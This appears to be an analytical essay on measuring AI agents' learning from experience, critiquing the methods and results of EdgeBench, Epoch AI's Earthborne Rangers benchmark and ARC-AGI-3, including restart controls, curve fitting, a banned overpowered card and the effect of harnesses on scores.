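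Agents can also learn plenty within each two-hour attempt in the restart condition, which improves the result of that attempt. *SEAR* (2026), which used a similar comparison for agents that write robot control policies, states that both conditions let the agent revise its work, so the experiment compares ways of allocating a budget and doesn't remove learning. The 6.9 points are neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Opus 4.8 learned, because they include work that isn't learning and leave out learning that happened within each two-hour attempt.

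The measured difference also depends on the length of the short attempts. Attempts of 12 hours would make the two conditions identical, while attempts of five minutes would barely give the agent time to read the instructions, so the continuous run would easily score higher. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), with a budget of 40 iterations, starting afresh after every iteration gave an expected best reward of 36.4, against 45.4 for the best mixture of longer and shorter runs. According to *SEAR*, whether splitting a fixed budget helps depends on how long the model needs for its first success. Two hours is a reasonable choice for EdgeBench, given how much of their final scores the agents had reached by then, but a different length would have given a different number.

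*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* varied the time limit in a related experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol had 15, 30 or 60 minutes for each of a series of research tasks, and either kept its state from earlier tasks or was reset before each one. With more time, the agent that kept its state started further ahead but finished with a smaller lead, probably because the reset agent used the extra time to discover the same things itself.

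The restart control's 6.9-point difference is an average over 17 tasks, so a few tasks could account for much of it. In a different EdgeBench experiment, on 14 tasks, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write down a goal and keep it active throughout the run. Its average rose from 26.1 to 31.8, but two of the tasks supplied about four-fifths of that improvement. The restart control also tested only one model, so its result is good evidence of a benefit but a rough measure of its size.

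### Files, notes and the context window

Separating the effect of lessons from the effect of finished work would take further controls on the same tasks. One fresh agent could receive the files but none of the history, and another could receive written lessons but no files. EdgeBench includes something close to the first control, although Zhu and colleagues ran it to compare harnesses. In their Ralph loop set-up, the harness starts a new agent at least every two hours. The new agent has an empty context window but can access the same files and a progress log with notes and the judge's feedback.

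On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 in one continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively. Repeatedly emptying the context window did not lower average scores, so for these two models nearly everything useful from earlier hours must have been in the files and the log, or easy to recover from them. We can't tell from this result how much the lessons and the finished work each contributed, because the new agent gets both. But an agent's long memory of its own conversation probably wasn't the most important factor. The effect varied a lot by task. With the loop, GPT-5.5 scored 23.7 points higher on the groundwater leak and 19.8 points lower on writing a compiler.

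Context window size still makes some difference. Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. They take this as a sign that longer context helps the agent retain experience.

The timing fits that explanation poorly. If the larger window helped mainly by preserving lessons from earlier hours, its lead should have grown as the smaller window lost more of those lessons to compaction. Instead, the lead was already there after two hours and then shrank slightly. A simpler explanation is that the larger window lets the agent see more of its code and documentation at once, which helps from the start. However, the lead might also have shrunk because both versions were running out of easy points, which could hide a growing benefit from memory. The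 experiment shows that a larger window gives better results on day-long tasks, but not whether it makes the agent learn more.

### The log-sigmoid curve

EdgeBench is best known for a different result. Scores on single tasks are jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but when Zhu and colleagues averaged all 134 tasks they got a smooth curve that follows a simple formula:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

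Here $S(t)$ is the average best-so-far score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the curve's ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and $\beta$ sets the curve's steepness. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic. For Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1 reproduce the published scores to within about 0.4 points. The formula gives 39.3 after two hours, 48.5 after six and 51.6 after twelve, compared with published scores of 39.0, 48.1 and 51.3.

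The fit is very close for all five models, with an average $R^2$ of 0.998 (1 would be a perfect fit). It stays close in runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, though only two models did the longest runs, and the results don't show whether the curve holds beyond 72 hours. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point. This is useful for planning, but a small error was easier to achieve because the models' averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

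Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why learning should follow this curve. They imagine a task's score as many small units, such as tests to pass or lemmas to prove, and let $x$ be the fraction of attainable units that the agent has unlocked. Each unlocked unit makes some others easier to reach. A working parser, for instance, lets an agent start testing the rest of a compiler. If these links are spread evenly enough, progress is proportional both to what the agent has unlocked and to what remains, or $x(1-x)$. The theory then assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so that equal progress in difficulty takes equal multiples of time. Together these assumptions give

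$$\frac{dx}{d \ln t} = \beta x (1-x)$$

and solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid formula.

The derivation is valid given its assumptions, but one of them looks doubtful. The average over many tasks follows a single log-sigmoid only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. The per-task scores that ByteDance Seed publishes with its software vary widely. After two hours, Opus 4.8 had 72.5 of its final 74.0 points on a vehicle-routing task, but 7.5 of its final 48.4 on the groundwater leak task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can fail when midpoints are this spread out, and describe the theory as one mechanism that would be enough to produce the curve.

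Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The table gives each curve's typical error, in points on the 100-point scale, across the 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs combined.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The data rule out the straight line fairly clearly, but the other curves differ by only about a hundredth of a point, which is too little to choose between them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and prefer the log-sigmoid because it matches their theory. The Weibull curve is the troublesome alternative because its simplest form describes repeated independent attempts at one task, with no learning.

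The problem goes deeper than a close contest between formulas, since repeated attempts can produce the log-sigmoid itself. Suppose an agent never learns and solves each task by luck, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ successes per hour. The chance that it has solved the task by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Now suppose the tasks differ in difficulty, so that $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$, which means many hard tasks and a few easy ones. The average over all tasks is

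$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + mt} = \frac{1}{1 + (1/m)/t}$$

This is the log-sigmoid with $\beta = 1$ and a midpoint of $1/m$, and Opus 4.8's scores suggest a $\beta$ of about 1. Real agents don't work by pure luck, and the gravitational-wave run certainly didn't, but the shape of the average curve is no evidence either way. The evidence that agents do better than repeated sampling comes from the restart control, which covered 17 tasks and one model, and the other tens of thousands of hours add little to it.

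*Avalon-M1* used the same formula to describe 784 runs on 49 of the public EdgeBench tasks. Its system is very different, with a lead agent that hires other agents and divides the work among them. The runs lasted up to 12 hours, with four budgets. The curves again track the best score so far, so they have the same ambiguity.

### Learning speed across model generations

Zhu and colleagues also report that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. To exclude what a model already knew, they picked 18 tasks on which the models scored about the same at their first attempt, on average 6.9 out of 100. They then gave models released between September 2025 and May 2026 two hours on each task, three times, and called the increase in score the learning speed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex had 221 days earlier, which is a doubling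 every 74 days for those two models alone. The three-month figure comes from a line fitted to the top two models at each release date, so it rests on few data points.

The improvement is large enough that it is surely real, but it is doubtful that it measures learning. Models with the same first score can still differ in what they know. Two agents might each begin by submitting a rough skeleton of a program, to check that it runs, and score 7. After two hours, one has finished most of the program and scores 47, while the other has added little and scores 12. The first has improved eight times as much. It may have learned faster, or it may be a better programmer that needed two hours to write what it could do from the start. When every model starts near 7, the increase over two hours is just the two-hour score minus about 7, and it is unsurprising that newer models get better two-hour scores.

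Zhu and colleagues support their reading by noting that newer models don't all submit more often, and that a larger share of their submissions set a new best score. This is evidence against the idea that newer models only make more attempts, but greater skill could also explain the larger share, because a better programmer's submissions improve the score more often. The share is also a poor guide to performance. In the 12-hour runs, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of the five models but finished well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

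Measuring speed per hour also favors models that generate text faster, because they get more done in two hours. An agent that starts at 7 can improve by 93 points at most, so the doubling can't go on for long on these tasks. A restart control for each generation would be a much better test. If newer models learn faster, the advantage of one two-hour run over, say, six 20-minute runs should grow from one generation to the next.

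Newer models have been slow to appear in this kind of experiment, and in November 2026 ByteDance Seed's leaderboard still listed only the original five. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, and the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37. Many runs kept making progress for hours, including runs that never passed, and a large share of the total cost went on the final hour of failed runs. This steady progress shows that agents can work productively for hours, but it doesn't show that they learn within a task, because an agent that proves five lemmas every hour also makes steady progress without getting faster.

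## Testing whether practice helps at an unfamiliar game

In a day-long programming task, an agent carries over both half-finished work and any lessons from one hour to the next, and experimenters struggle to separate their effects. A game that always restarts from the same position avoids this problem because only the lessons carry over between playthroughs. A practice effect is the improvement caused by earlier playthroughs, measured against the same player with little or no practice.

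*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests whether practice improves agents' scores. Agents play one published board game repeatedly, and most of the playthroughs are for learning only. Practice made no visible difference to scores when the benchmark came out in July 2026, but it did by October.

### Why an obscure board game

Epoch AI wanted a game that agents play badly at first, but with nothing obvious to stop them from improving. It chose Earthborne Rangers, in which the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. The game is fairly obscure, so a model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training. It consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so an agent that is bad at reading images can still do well. An experienced person needs two to four hours to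 play the part that the benchmark uses, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. Shorter puzzle games would leave less to learn, since models are already fairly good at many of them.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives two reasons to care about the result. An agent that learns unfamiliar work through practice could become useful in a job it does badly at first. It could also acquire dangerous abilities after release that pre-release tests would miss.

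Testing on Earthborne Rangers alone gives a narrower result than testing on the 20 invented games of Learn2Play Bench. An agent might improve, or fail to improve, because of some peculiarity of Earthborne Rangers.

### Playthroughs, notes and scoring

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Hostile creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which moves cards from the top of the deck to a separate pile, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of resources all at once. Epoch AI estimates that an expert suffers about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds out of a day, while random play incurs 3.5 fatigue and lasts only 5.3 rounds. These figures fit a simple formula. If a player uses up one card per round anyway and loses $f$ more to fatigue, a day lasts

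$$\frac{24}{1+f}$$

rounds. A player who ignores a hostile creature to chase an objective gives up later rounds in which to complete others.

One playthrough covers the first five days of a campaign that runs for 20 to 25 days. The player can achieve up to 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and certain notable events, but has to discover what they are. The agent has a compressed rulebook in its instructions and can look up any card, the full rules and a map. It can also write notes to a directory, which Epoch AI encourages because notes are the agent's only way to keep specific information after its context is compacted.

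In the standard version, the agent plays the game ten times per run. The agent is told that only the last two playthroughs count and that it can use the first eight to explore. The score for the run is the better of the last two, and Epoch AI normally does five runs per model. Exploring in the first eight playthroughs can't lower the score, so an agent has no reason to play safe early on.

### The ablated learning score

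To find out how much practice adds, Epoch AI runs the same agent in an "ablated" version, which removes the practice to see what difference it makes. The agent gets only two playthroughs and an instruction to score as high as possible immediately. The ablated learning score is

$$L = \bar{S}_{10} - \bar{S}_{2}$$

where $\bar{S}_{10}$ is the average score of the ten-playthrough runs and $\bar{S}_{2}$ that of the two-playthrough runs. If an agent averages 12 objectives after eight rounds of practice and 9 without them, its learning score is 3.

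This design avoids two of the problems with comparing early and late scores. The unpractised copy plays for points, so deliberate exploration can't make the starting level look worse than it is. Each copy's score is the better of two playthroughs, so the practised copy doesn't get more chances at a lucky score.

The control also includes some experience, because a single playthrough is long and the agent can use what it learned in the first playthrough in the second. Strictly, $L$ measures the benefit of eight additional playthroughs, so an agent that did all its learning in its first playthrough could have a learning score close to zero.

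Taking the better of two scores also favors agents whose scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose practice makes an agent try riskier strategies, which raises its standard deviation from two objectives to four but leaves its average unchanged. Its learning score would still be about 1.1.

### Flat scores in July 2026

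Epoch AI published its first results on 1 July, before it introduced the ablated score. In that version of the benchmark, agents played 10 or 30 times, and Epoch AI averaged their scores over the final fifth of the playthroughs. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat. All three remained far below the 20 objectives one experienced human player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but Epoch AI attributes this to higher initial scores.

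GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1 fatigue per round, which left them with 7.7 rounds a day, about half as many as an expert gets. Epoch AI found that they didn't get better at avoiding fatigue. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the flat scores that practice didn't help, because fatigue is averaged over nearly 40 rounds in each playthrough, while the score is a single number that can depend on whether one mission succeeds.

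The choice of deck matters even more than play within a round. The strongest deck might allow twice the maximum score of the weakest, so a sensible player would use the learning playthroughs to try many. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. But every model used one type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and some never tried a second. Narrow exploration can't fully explain the weak results, because Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8 and still scored lower.

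In playthroughs 21 to 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped practising and ended each game as fast as it could to reach the scored ones. Its fatigue was very low in those games, but only because it ended the day in ways that cause none. Its flat curve therefore includes four playthroughs from which it could hardly have learned anything.

An agent that doesn't improve may be failing to work out the right lessons, or it may know them and fail to apply them. To help tell which, Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. So the agents could make some use of lessons they hadn't produced themselves, but they still played far below expert level, even though Epoch AI regarded the guide as practically an answer key.

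That second conclusion depended on the guide. Epoch AI later wrote a better one, which recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to a high score, and it had a larger effect. The first guide may have been too vague to follow, in which case the agents had less trouble applying advice than it had seemed.

### Gains from practice by October

In late July, Epoch AI introduced the ablated learning score and began running each model at least ten times instead of one to three. At first, this confirmed the null result. The models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero, meaning that some agents did no better, or even did worse, with more practice. Epoch AI attributes this to poor notes.

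By October, frontier models had begun to benefit from practice. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models gained between two and three. Five objectives is nearly a quarter of the maximum score, and more than any model had gained from the original strategy guide. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes, which would explain the change.

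The gain of five is probably the least reliable, because Epoch AI tests models in several settings and the largest of several noisy results tends to be too high. Even the smaller gains are uncertain for any one model. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of three objectives, the difference between two averages of five runs each would have a standard error of about 1.9, so a gain of two or three could easily be chance. Several models are much less likely to all show gains of this size by chance.

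The benchmark had also changed since July. From 21 August, for example, the instructions state more clearly that agents are responsible for discovering the 21 objectives. An agent that understands this has more reason to explore and to write down what it finds, so the new wording could have raised learning scores by itself. Running GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 again under the current rules would show how much of the change in scores comes from the models. The clearer instruction is unlikely to explain all of it, since agents had been told from the beginning to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

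Practice beyond ten playthroughs didn't seem to help. Epoch AI also ran models for 18 playthroughs, but stopped in September because the extra ones consistently had little effect for their cost. Many of those models had learned nothing from ten playthroughs, so it is unsurprising that they learned nothing from 18. Longer runs are worth testing again with a model that gains five objectives from ten playthroughs.

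### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than all earlier models. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to the summary of the researcher's reports on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card that lets the player avoid much of the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had played the card, but none had worked out how to get the full benefit from it. On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and from all the reference material.

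Whether Astra learned this trick depends on what it would have done without practice. The card's text is available through the lookup tool before the first playthrough, so a sufficiently good reader could spot its potential at once, which would show ability rather than learning. Alternatively, Astra may have noticed over several playthroughs that it kept running out of cards, and then realised that this card solved the problem. That would be a very valuable kind of learning. We would expect a high share of perfect scores after ten playthroughs in either case. Astra's scores in two-playthrough runs with the card allowed would settle the question, because if those were nearly perfect too, practice contributed little.

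Epoch AI accepts that using the card is legitimate, and its best human participant used it too. It banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". This is reasonable for a benchmark, because when one insight can take a score from mediocre to perfect, a run's score mostly reflects whether the agent had that insight.

But the ban also changes what counts as learning. Good players of many games improve by finding an overpowered combination, and a benchmark without one favours agents that improve gradually. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, writes that Astra discovered a creative way to break the benchmark. If Astra discovered it through play, it was learning from practice, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

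Retroactive changes can make old and new scores impossible to compare. Epoch AI tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so the ban probably matters little for earlier models. It matters more when comparing models with people, because the human participants played before the ban and the best of them used the card. The top human score on Epoch AI's charts therefore comes from an easier game than the one models now play. As a side experiment, new models also play with the card allowed, which would allow a fairer comparison.

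### Compaction settings and the null result

A null result shows that an agent didn't improve under particular conditions. If those conditions kept it from using an ability it has, a problem called under-elicitation, a different set-up could reverse the result. EBR-bench illustrates how much one technical setting can matter.

The first version of the benchmark compacted an agent's history when it reached 250,000 tokens. In late July, Epoch AI raised the threshold to about 90% of each model's context window, which let agents keep far more of their history. It then tested five models at both thresholds. The table shows how much better or worse each model did at the lower threshold.

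| Model | Percentage points | Objectives out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

The change meant to give the agents more to work with made GPT-5.5 much worse, possibly because models recall less from long contexts. Fable 5 seems to handle long contexts better, and it lost 2.5 objectives at the lower threshold. No single setting was best for all five models, and the largest effects were as big as most of the gains from practice that Epoch AI reported in October.

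These figures don't show that July's null result was a mistake, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had stayed flat at a threshold of 250,000 tokens, the better setting for both. The table also gives total scores, not learning scores. Agents compact their history several times in each playthrough, so a bad setting also harms the two-playthrough control, and subtracting the control's score cancels part of the harm. Measuring how much compaction affects learning would require running the control at both thresholds too.

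For a while, Epoch AI reported the better of the two results for each model. This avoids penalizing a model for a setting that happens to suit it badly, but it also raises scores slightly. Since September, Epoch AI has used 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series, mainly to save money.

The harness could also have held the agents back. The July experiments used a simple one that alternates between reasoning and acting. Epoch AI tried Claude Code, Codex and code execution in a few informal experiments and saw no significant improvement. In September it added a version in which a head agent can direct up to four subagents, each playing its own game, hoping they would explore more strategies. But playing in parallel limits learning, because four agents that play at once can't start with lessons from each other's games, and eight learning playthroughs become two rounds of four.

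### The Generality Labs audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version in July. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game as a task for models, apart from a software bug that Epoch AI later fixed. They were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. They thought it may measure continual learning, but that it is a weaker test because it does too little to elicit that learning. Epoch AI published replies to five suggestions and partly adopted one.

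The auditors noted that an agent can carry lessons forward only through its notes and compaction summaries, and suggested switching these off to isolate their effects. Epoch AI agreed, but judged that an agent couldn't practically play without either, since it fills its context window several times per playthrough. It offered the ablated learning score as an approximation, because a run of two playthroughs involves much less note-taking and compaction. That score measures whether practice helps, but not how it helps. A version with summaries but no notes would be a useful addition, and the agent could still keep playing after its context window filled.

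Agents often left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors therefore wanted to force agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers the ability and inclination to keep good notes part of what it is measuring. It also rejected a proposal to warn agents before each compaction and to schedule compactions between games, because agents on long tasks have to cope with interruptions and it wants to know whether they can.

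The auditors also asked for substantially more playthroughs. Epoch AI had already begun the runs of 18 that it later dropped.

The last suggestion was to use the same compaction method for every model. Epoch AI found this compelling but kept each developer's own method, since customers are likely to use it on long tasks. As a result, a difference between two models' learning scores may come from their developers' summarising software. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which model learns better, but not for someone who wants to know which product learns better on the job.

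Most of the disagreement is about whether the benchmark should measure what agents can learn with help or what they do learn when left alone. Epoch AI chose the latter and concedes that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn. Its July result is therefore good evidence that agents then didn't improve at this game with little help, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't have improved with more. The October gains also count against part of the criticism, because a set-up that made learning impossible would have stopped Opus 5.5 from improving too.

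### Comparing people with agents

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch AI paid 15 people $30 an hour to play the same version of the game, for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early. The participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and varied in their experience with games, including this one. They played through a text interface with nearly the same information as the agents, and Epoch AI strongly encouraged them not to search the internet. They earned a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and 50% for at least 15. With GPT-6 Astra, the average performance of frontier models passed that of the median participant, and some runs matched the best participant.

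People's and agents' game scores are fairly comparable, apart from the banned card, but their learning scores aren't. An experimenter can start a fresh copy of an agent and tell it to play for points, but a person who has played ten times can't become a beginner again. Epoch AI therefore calculates a person's learning score by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two in the same series of games.

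The human players knew that their first playthroughs wouldn't count, so they may have explored instead of pursuing objectives. That could lower their early scores and make them look like faster learners than they are, just as early exploration inflates learning gain. Epoch AI read the records of the games and found nobody who treated the early ones as throwaway, and it argues that beginners would score low at such a difficult game anyway. This makes a large distortion less likely, but a person who tries hard to learn can still score lower than if they had played only for points.

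Other differences put the human learners at a disadvantage. Participants who already knew Earthborne Rangers had less to learn, which lowers their learning scores. Participants could also stop early if they announced that their next two playthroughs would be scored, which prevented them from picking their best games afterwards. As a result, some had less practice than the agents, who always played all ten playthroughs.

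An ablated score is possible for a group of humans, though not for one person, so Epoch AI's claim that it isn't possible with humans is too broad. An experimenter could randomly assign some beginners to two scored playthroughs and others to ten, then compare the averages, as with the agents. This would need many more than 13 participants, because people differ from one another far more than fresh copies of the same model do.

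## Measuring how much experience an agent needs

The ablated learning score measures how much eight extra playthroughs help an agent, but not whether two would have been enough. Learning efficiency is the performance an agent reaches per unit of experience, such as an action, a playthrough or a submission. Agents with the same final score can differ a lot in learning efficiency. For example, if one agent reaches 12 objectives at Earthborne Rangers after two playthroughs and another does so after eight, the first needed a quarter of the experience.

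An agent that needs little experience can still use a lot of time, tokens or money. The agent that needs only two playthroughs might think for an hour before each move and cost ten times as much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how slow or risky it is to gain experience. A programming agent can rerun its tests in seconds, so it loses little by trying things out, but an agent that changes settings on a live payment system can't safely make many mistakes.

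The best-known test of learning efficiency is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) launched in March 2026. It scores agents by how many actions they need.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games. At each turn the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the agent has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game, ls20, in which the player carries a symbol, has to change it to match a target and must reach the target before running out of energy. The player also has to discover that each refuelling station works only once.

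Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so book knowledge should help little. Random play sometimes gets through a tutorial, but it didn't beat the later levels when the designers tested it with runs of up to a million steps.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The official scores for commercial models come from 55 of those private games.

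### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with at least ten people on each game. Nobody played a game twice, so the results measure how well people play a game the first time they see it.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

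The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Players who gave up don't count, so on a hard level the baseline comes from better-than-average players and is harder for an agent to beat.

The payment scheme probably had the opposite effect. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for every game they finished, so they could earn more by playing quickly. Pressing keys to see what happens is often faster than thinking, because a keypress takes a fraction of a second. People who were trying to save actions would probably have needed fewer.

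### Scoring a level

If the baseline is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. Suppose five people complete a level in 22, 26, 30, 45 and 80 actions, which makes the baseline 30. An agent that takes 40 actions scores $(30/40)^2 = 0.56$, and one that takes 60 scores only 0.25. ARC Prize stops the agent after five times the baseline, here 150 actions, when it could score no more than 0.04 anyway.

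An agent that beats the baseline can score above 1, but ARC Prize caps the level score at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. (The formula printed in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text also gives 1.15.) The score for a game with $n$ levels is a weighted average in which later levels count for more:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

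Unfinished levels score zero, and the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If the example level is the fourth of six, its weight is 4/21, so the agent that took 40 actions earns 10.7 percentage points out of about 19. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

This total mixes learning efficiency with completion. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that finishes all six levels using twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, although it has worked out the whole game.

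The count also combines the actions an agent uses to discover the rules with those it needs to carry out the solution. If the shortest solution to the example level takes 25 actions, the baseline player's 30 actions included five extra and the agent's 40 included 15 extra. The agent took only a third more actions in total, but three times as many extra actions, whether through exploration or mistakes.

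### From under 1% to a perfect score

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The forum commenter momom2 objects that ARC Prize chose a metric that guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. That is a fair criticism of the 100% figure for humans, but the squaring explains little of the models' failure. In a six-level game, the first level, which is the tutorial, is worth 4.8% of the score. A model that finished only the tutorials, using three times the baseline actions, would score about 0.5% with the squaring and 1.6% without it.

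By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The table gives the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

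| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

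The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 points at low effort.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

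Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but it cost around 25 times as much per game. Its $17,332 total comes to about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The November models raised the scores further. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, with the Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. That score almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter, in which case the harness determines which of the two models ranks higher.

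### What the two harnesses carry forward

Harnesses also changed the results in Learn2Play Bench, but those harnesses differed in many ways at once. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts long histories.

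Preserving a model's reasoning matters because the reasoning contains its conclusions. Suppose an agent clicks a red square, sees a wall disappear and works out that red squares remove the nearest wall. The record of the game still contains the click and the grids before and after it, but if the harness discards the reasoning, the agent keeps the conclusion only if it also wrote it in its notes. Otherwise it has to work out the rule again on the next turn, and it may reach a different answer and waste actions on it.

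OpenAI found this pattern when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages, including the model's early observations. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

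Astra could do better with notes alone because its notes were good. ARC Prize says Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the coordinates of each control and the steps of unfinished plans. Astra's standard score partly measures this kind of note-taking.

The harness may also partly explain the low scores in March. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored zero with and without the harness. The harness let the model search its own history with code. Its designers had seen some of the public games, so these results are weak evidence about how the March models would have done on the private games with it.

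According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by defending the standard harness, saying that it treats every company's model alike. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize has reported both standard and adapter scores since September, which seems right. The adapter score is more useful to a developer choosing a product, while the standard score shows whether a model can put what it learns into words it can use later.

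### Explanations for a low action count

Astra must have learned a good deal from the games themselves, because the games were private, nobody told it the rules and random play fails. But ARC-AGI-3 has no control in which the agent lacks that experience, so we can't tell how much each piece of it helped. One possible control would start a fresh copy of the agent at the fifth level. The number of extra actions it needed, compared with the agent that had played the first four levels, would show how much playing those levels helped.

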